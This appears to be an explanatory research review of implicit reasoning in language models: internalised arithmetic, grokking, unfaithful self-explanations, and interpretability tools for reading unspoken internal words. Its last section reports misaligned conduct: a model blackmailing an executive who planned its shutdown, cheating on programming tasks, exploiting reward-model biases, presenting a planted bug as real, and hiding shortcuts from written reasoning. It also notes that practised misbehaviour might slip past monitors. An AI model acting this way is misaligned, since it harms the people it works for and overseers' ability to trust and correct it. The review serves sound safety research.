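Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained models to answer without written steps by gradually removing the steps from the training examples, a method they call stepwise internalisation. To calculate 12 × 34, a model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. It writes the digits of each number in reverse order, so the steps are "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer is "8 0 4". The researchers then delete the first "8" and continue training, so the model has to go straight from the question to "4 + 0 6 3". They keep deleting from the left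 until only the question and the answer remain.

They tried this on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers:

| Digits in each number | Accuracy with written steps | Direct answers, ordinary training | Direct answers, stepwise internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

Memorisation can't explain the result in the last row, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers and the model trained on only 808,000 examples. It must have been computing the products, even though it no longer wrote out the steps, which normally take 246 tokens. This is strong evidence that a model can stop writing out a computation and still perform it. Deng and colleagues did not examine the model's internal states, so the result doesn't show whether the computation used unspoken words.

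The method did not teach the model to handle eleven-digit numbers without any written steps, but accuracy stayed above 70% when the researchers removed enough steps to make the model four times as fast. Mistral 7B solved 51% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems after stepwise internalisation, compared with 38% after ordinary training to answer directly and 68% with written steps. Phi-3 3.8B hardly benefited, rising from 28% to 31%.

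Training was also fragile. When the researchers removed 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8, the model failed to learn seven-digit multiplication. Of two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random starting point, one succeeded and the other failed. Later methods change the model's architecture or have it reason through a series of internal vectors. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds feedback on each internal step, which makes this kind of training more stable.

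*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which introduced an earlier method, compares silent reasoning in models to people skipping explicit steps once they have thoroughly learned a concept. The comparison is only partly apt, because people often drop the steps on their own. GPT-2 Small multiplied perfectly with written steps, and more practice of that kind would have rewarded it for continuing to write them. Practice made direct answers possible, but the model stopped writing the steps because the researchers deleted them from its training examples.

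### What a model computes after the steps are gone

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) used stepwise internalisation to train a much smaller model, with two layers of four attention heads each, to multiply four-digit numbers. The model reached 100% accuracy. With ordinary training, the same model and a 12-layer one both stayed at about 1%.

To see what the model has to compute, number the digits of *a* and *b* from the right, starting at zero. Each digit of the answer depends on a column sum plus a carry:

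*ĉ*ₖ = (sum of all *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + *r*ₖ₋₁

The answer's digit is the last digit of *ĉ*ₖ, and the carry *r*ₖ is what remains without it. For 12 × 34, the first column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The second gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model writes 0 and carries 1. The third gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

In the first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each number and stores a combination of the two at the current position. When the model produces a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs it needs. A linear probe recovered *ĉ*ₖ much more accurately from this model than from the one with ordinary training. The model's final layer also represents the even digits as one pentagon and the odd digits as another, parallel to it, which resembles the circles in the addition studies.

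The model seems to multiply differently once it stops writing out the steps. Its written steps multiplied the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time and kept a running total. Its attention pattern instead collects the digit pairs for one column of the answer at a time. So a computation may also change form when the model stops writing it out. A researcher who looked inside the model only for the values it used to write could miss the computation.

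Under ordinary training, the model quickly learns the first digit and the last two digits of the answer, then one more. It then fails to learn the rest, for a reason unrelated to its size. The middle digits depend on many pairs of digits at once, and Bai and colleagues conclude that training settles on a solution that ignores most of those pairs.

They tested this explanation by also training the model to predict *ĉ*ₖ from the output of two attention heads at each digit of the answer. The two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written steps, and it had learned a similar way of collecting digit pairs. The written steps were therefore one way to guide training towards a working procedure, and a model can learn to do a computation silently without first learning it in written form.

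In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that multiplication doesn't require combining distant digits. Wei arranged the products of binary digits on a grid and trained a 321-parameter network to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of up to 6 bits, the network multiplied 4,096-bit numbers correctly in every test. This shows that the difficulty depends on how the problem is laid out. But the network had to apply its rule 4,106 times to reach those answers, and a language model can't repeat a step that often in one forward pass. Wei also cites work by Qiu and colleagues in which better training methods raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9%, so transformers can learn the task even when ordinary training fails.

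Neither study shows that practice moved anything out of the J-space. Both predate the J-lens, and a two-layer network trained only on digits may not have unspoken words in any useful sense. Questions that link facts about people or places are more informative, because their intermediate results have names.

### How much training do direct answers need?

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that chain several facts together. The models had to answer immediately. In a world of 500 people and 20 relations, they needed roughly this many training questions to answer new ones correctly at least 80% of the time:

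| Facts in the chain | Questions of that length only | With shorter questions first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The last column counts only full-length questions. With four facts, accuracy jumped from 6% with one million training questions to 100% with two million. Most of this data was needed because there were so many possible combinations of relations. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough even for chains of four facts.

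Yao and colleagues varied how many different questions a model saw and, for most of the tasks, kept the number of training updates the same. Variety helped, so the result is little evidence about the effect of repetition, which is what practice usually means.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied repetition by training an eight-layer model on single facts and on some of the two-fact combinations that follow from them. After about 14,000 updates, the model answered nearly all of its training questions correctly, but no more than 9% of new combinations. After roughly 50 times as many updates on the same data, it answered new combinations almost perfectly, a delayed improvement called grokking.

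This model memorised the answers first and acquired a procedure later, which is the reverse of the order instance theory describes in people. Wang and colleagues explain this by how much each solution has to store. Memorising the answers requires storing every combination separately, whereas the procedure requires at most two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers for the first step and one in the upper layers for the second. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which gradually favours the solution that stores less.

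The order depends on the training data. When the data contained 18 combinations for each individual fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning the training questions. Even after two million updates, though, the model had not learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own. Training did not reward it for storing a second copy of those facts in its upper layers.

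Wang and colleagues also looked at the intermediate answer, such as "Michelle" in a question about when Barack's wife was born. The logit lens could read it in a middle layer throughout the delayed improvement. Replacing the activation there had very little effect on the final answer at first, but considerably more as training continued. More practice therefore made the model depend more on an activation in which the lens could read a word, which, if anything, counts against the idea that practice moves computation away from words. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the researchers replaced the whole activation, not only the part that corresponds to the word.

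*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to tracking how a model's use of an intermediate result changes during training. Suppose one question is about the employer of Anna's mother and another is about the birthplace of Ben's brother. The researchers would copy the activation that should represent Anna's mother into the question about Ben. If the model can use that activation as an intermediate result, it should give the birthplace of Anna's mother.

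The transfer almost never worked while the model was still memorising, even though the logit lens could already read the intermediate from the activation 92% of the time. It worked only after the model began to answer new combinations. A study that only read words from the activations at each stage of training would have found almost no change and missed when the model started using them.

Training can also teach a model a shortcut instead of a memorised answer or the full procedure. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models on chains of additions and subtractions such as "a = 3 + 4, b = a + 5". When the steps always came in order, the model learned to work out each value and use it in the next step. It solved every problem with up to five steps, the most it had seen in training, along with 99% of six-step problems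 and nearly 90% of seven-step problems.

When the steps came in varying order, the model learned to combine the numbers directly without working out *a*. This works for addition, where 3, 4 and 5 give the same total in any order. It fails for "b = 5 − a", where the model needs the value of *a* before it can subtract. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in large language models of the time.

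Shortcuts complicate any test of practice. A model that uses a shortcut can answer many new problems correctly, so it hasn't simply memorised answers. It never computes the intermediate result, so changing that result has no effect. A researcher could easily mistake this for a computation that had moved outside the J-space.

### An experiment on practice itself

These training studies all predate the J-lens, so none measured how much a model depends on its unspoken words. A direct test would make the same swaps on one task after increasing amounts of training.

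Countries would be a good subject for this experiment, because J-lens swaps of country names usually worked in Sonnet 4.5. Researchers could take an open model in which such swaps also work and teach it invented facts, such as "Mira comes from France". They could then have it practise naming the capital of Mira's country without writing "France". Earlier work found that models can combine an invented fact with one they already know, so the model should be able to do this early in training.

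After 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rounds of practice, the researchers would swap "France" for "China" among the unspoken words and see whether the answer moved from "Paris" towards "Beijing". They would also repeat the split test from the two-hop prompts, swapping only the remainder of "France" while holding its J-space part fixed. If practice moves the computation out of the J-space, the first swap should change the answer less as training continues, and the second should change it more.

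If both swaps stopped working, the model might have memorised "Paris" as the answer for Mira. To check, the researchers could teach it that Mira now comes from China, without mentioning any capital. The model should then answer "Beijing" if it still works out the capital from Mira's country, or "Paris" if it has memorised the answer.

The experiment should also separate the effect of practice from that of routine. One copy of the model would always name the capital. A second copy would answer the same number of questions, but these would switch at random between the capital, the language and the continent. Neel Nanda's argument about shared formats implies that only the first copy should develop a private connection, because only that copy always uses the country for the same purpose. If the swap's effect weakened equally in both copies, practice would be the more likely cause.

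The experiment would need two controls. First, training can shift the directions that represent words, so the researchers would need to refit the lens at every stage and confirm that the swap still changes the answer when the model has to name Mira's country. Second, practice makes a model more confident, so a swap might fail to overturn "Paris" even if the model still relied on "France" as much as before. The researchers would therefore need to measure how far each swap shifts the scores of the two capitals and compare this with the effect of swapping "Paris" and "Beijing" directly.

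## What do self-reports and monitors miss about routine computation?

Experiments that follow a computation through training require access to a model's activations. Asking the model how it does a task would be much easier, but models can be wrong about this even when the task is simple.

### How Claude explains an addition

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then to explain how it got 95. Its explanation was that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its circuits actually use two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that finds the last digit. The explanation is partly right, because the second path does combine the 6 and the 9, but nothing is carried from the ones to the tens.

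Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe the method taught at school, but it learned to add through training that adjusted its weights until its answers were right. No text describes the resulting circuits. A model's fluent explanation of a well-practised skill may therefore describe how people do the task.

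The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. If the model had written the same steps before answering, they could have been part of the calculation.

Dehaene and Naccache compare this case with people who misdescribe their own thinking. They write that human introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thought, and that people often invent explanations for the rest. In choice blindness experiments, people choose one of two photographs, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other. Many then explain why they preferred the one they are holding. Some visual illusions change how large an object looks without changing how people reach for it. The J-space seems to show a similar gap between what a model does and what it reports, but Dehaene and Naccache say this "isn't yet sufficiently documented".

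They are right to be cautious, because the addition study predates the J-lens and didn't test which internal states the explanation came from. The line-width experiment is a closer parallel to the illusions. Swapping the number words changed the width that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported but not where it broke the line, so the report depended on an internal state that the line break didn't depend on. But the researchers caused this disagreement with the swap, and without it the model reported the width correctly. The experiment shows that a model's report can disagree with its routine computation, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

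A model can also give a correct answer but misdescribe how it got there. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the correct sum, 95, but its explanation didn't match the method it had used.

### Which part of a concept a model can name

A model's reports seem to depend on a small part of what it represents. The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Sonnet 4.5 thought of an item and named it, while the researchers swapped either the J-space part of a concept or the rest of it.

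To get a vector for a concept, the researchers gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name. They recorded the activation just before the model replied and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this vector with 16 J-lens vectors, which typically captured only 6–7% of its variance.

The items came from fourteen categories, such as sports. The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, so that a difference in strength couldn't explain the results. A swap succeeded if the new item became one of the model's five most likely outputs:

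| What the researchers swapped | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two names | 88% |
| The J-space parts of the two concepts | 59% |
| The remainders | 5% |
| The remainders, with the J-space held fixed | 0% |

The lens's definition favours the J-space part, but it didn't determine how little the other 93% of the variance would contribute. The zero is harder to interpret because holding the words fixed kept the original item active, as in the two-hop experiment, so the new item had to compete with it.

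### Injected thoughts

A second version of the experiment mostly avoids this competition because the model doesn't choose an item first. It builds on an introspection test that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in 2025, in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices anything. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), models could detect and describe the added concepts at least some of the time.

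Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought and asked it to report what it detected. They first tried this without injecting anything. When they began the model's answer by claiming it had detected a thought, the model was most likely to name "elephant". The lens had already ranked "elephant" highly while the model was reading the question, at the comma after "If so". This suggested that the model based its report on unspoken words that had been active earlier.

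To test the idea, the researchers injected the J-lens vectors of 100 concepts, one at a time, while the model read the question. The model named the injected concept in most trials. After they injected "lightning", for example, it did not say "lightning" until the point in its reply where it had to name the thought, so the injection did more than make it say the word at the first opportunity.

The researchers then injected the two parts of each concept vector separately. The J-space part led to a correct report nearly as often as the J-lens vector did. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength, and almost none when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

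Together, the two experiments suggest that a model can't directly report information that stays outside its J-space, which would include the character count while the model is breaking lines. But asking about the information can bring it into the J-space, just as a question about grammar can activate the word "adjective". A correct answer about a line's width therefore doesn't show that the model represented the width as a word before anyone asked. A self-report shows what the model can access when it answers, which may differ from what it used during the task.

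### Can another model read what the first cannot report?

Natural language autoencoders turn activations into sentences without asking the model anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version *ĥ*:

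loss = E[ ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² ]

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as an input, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries of the texts that the activations come from. At that stage, the rebuilt activations typically account for 30–40% of the variance in the originals, which rises to 60–80% after the main training.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and some contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer's description might include a particular king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually have the right theme even when the details are false. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

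Researchers can check a description of a model's activation by changing the description. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, and the description suggested it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house", so the description had evidently picked up something the model was using.

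These methods are less suited to a routine quantity such as a character count, because their descriptions often get details like exact counts wrong. The count also changes with every token, so researchers can't confirm it by looking for the same claim at the next position. A description could also omit something important and still get a good reconstruction score, because the missing 20–40% of the variance is more than the whole J-space usually accounts for.

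In an informal test, Pranav Viswanath injected concepts such as "secrecy", "elephants" and "democracy" into Llama 3.3 70B and used one of these autoencoders to look for those the model couldn't report. When Viswanath injected only the part of a concept outside the J-space, the model denied noticing anything, but the autoencoder named the concept almost every time. Viswanath also combined the outside part of one concept with the J-space part of another, such as "loneliness" with "justice". The autoencoder named both concepts, but the model only ever named the one from the J-space.

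Neel Nanda had doubted that the autoencoders were reliable enough to establish what a model is representing. Viswanath replies that injecting a concept solves this problem, because the researcher then knows which concept is there. The autoencoder also gave no false positives in four control conditions, such as injecting random directions.

The result depends heavily on how Viswanath divided the concepts, though. Viswanath used a single linear subspace instead of allowing a few J-lens vectors at a time, and tried several sizes. With 200 dimensions, the result was the opposite of what was expected, and the model named concepts from the outside part about half the time. The clear separation appeared with 2,000 dimensions, about a quarter of the dimensions in Llama's activations. Choosing the size after seeing the results favours the conclusion, so someone should repeat the test at that size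 with new concepts.

It is also unclear how far the outside part was from words. In neutral text, injecting it raised the log-probability of the concept's name by as much as 21, a more than billionfold increase in probability. The J-lens is designed to find directions with this kind of effect. Some of the unspoken word may therefore have remained in the outside part, or the injections may have been too strong for the lens's approximation, which assumes small changes.

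The verbalizer started as a copy of the same model and learned to describe information that the original couldn't report. If the result holds up, the original's inability to put this information into words comes from what it has learned to do with the information, and further training might remove that limit.

The test used only artificial injections, and Viswanath suggests line-counting as a natural next case. In a first attempt, the autoencoder gave vague descriptions and never stated the exact character count. A linear probe can recover that count almost perfectly, but only because researchers already know what to look for. Researchers still don't have a tool that is both open-ended and precise for finding routine computations that nobody has thought of.

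### Would a practised misbehaviour show up?

Developers also want to know when a model is planning to deceive them or break a rule. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-lens could help detect this in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, discovers that an executive who intends to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, words such as "leverage" and "threat" were active, along with "fake" and "fictional".

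The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the unspoken words that marked the situation as artificial. Its restraint therefore depended partly on those words, which a monitor could have read. The model usually also wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, so in this case a monitor could have learned much the same from the text.

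Written reasoning can become less informative when developers train on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This finding concerns what a model writes, not routine computation, since a model that doesn't mention a shortcut may still represent it in words it doesn't write.

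Gurnee and colleagues warn that the J-lens might miss a different kind of misbehaviour. If training reinforces a bad behaviour until it becomes a fixed circuit, the behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does. Their paper demonstrates no such case. The conjecture assumes that training can make a behaviour stop depending on unspoken words, which no experiment has yet shown.

They also studied two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and both showed signs of it in the J-space. The first had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" among its unspoken words at the start of each reply. They did this at four stages of training:

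| Stage of training | Words related to deception |
|---|---|
| Before any training on cheating | Almost none |
| After reading documents that describe ways to cheat | Common |
| After practising on programming tasks and learning to cheat | More common |
| After safety training | Less common, but still present |

The third stage showed more of these words than the second, which counts slightly against the conjecture, since there might have been fewer if practice had moved the cheating out of the J-space. But the model may not have practised for long enough, and the researchers didn't remove the words to see whether the cheating stopped. The words could reflect a general disposition to deceive, while the cheating itself depends on something else.

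The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, it tended to add chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores. "Reward" and "bias" were active at the start of its replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without this training.

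A monitor could use these words as a warning sign, but they may play no part in adding the chocolate. "Spanish" was active while Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage, but changing that word didn't change the language the model wrote in. If the words don't cause the misbehaviour, later training could remove them without stopping the misbehaviour.

Another experiment shows that a trained behaviour can depend on unspoken words. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted its work and asked for them. They then tested it without any interruption, by having it summarise the progress of an agent whose records showed that it had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. After the training, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real. Removing the J-lens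 vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22.

In a second test, where the model's instructions contained a hidden aim to mislead the user, removing such words reversed only part of the improvement. The training was also designed to make the model more likely to say these words, so their importance is not very surprising. A behaviour that a model learns by repeating an action might depend much less on these words.

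To test the conjecture directly, researchers could train a model on one narrow misbehaviour and check, as training continues, which related words are active and whether removing them stops the behaviour. Removal might stop working while the words are still active, in which case a monitor that only reads words would not detect the change.

Even then, developers could look for the misbehaviour in what the model does. A routine misbehaviour would occur often and in much the same form, so it should be easier to find by comparing many outputs. A well-practised behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances would be harder to find, because developers might never see it in their tests.
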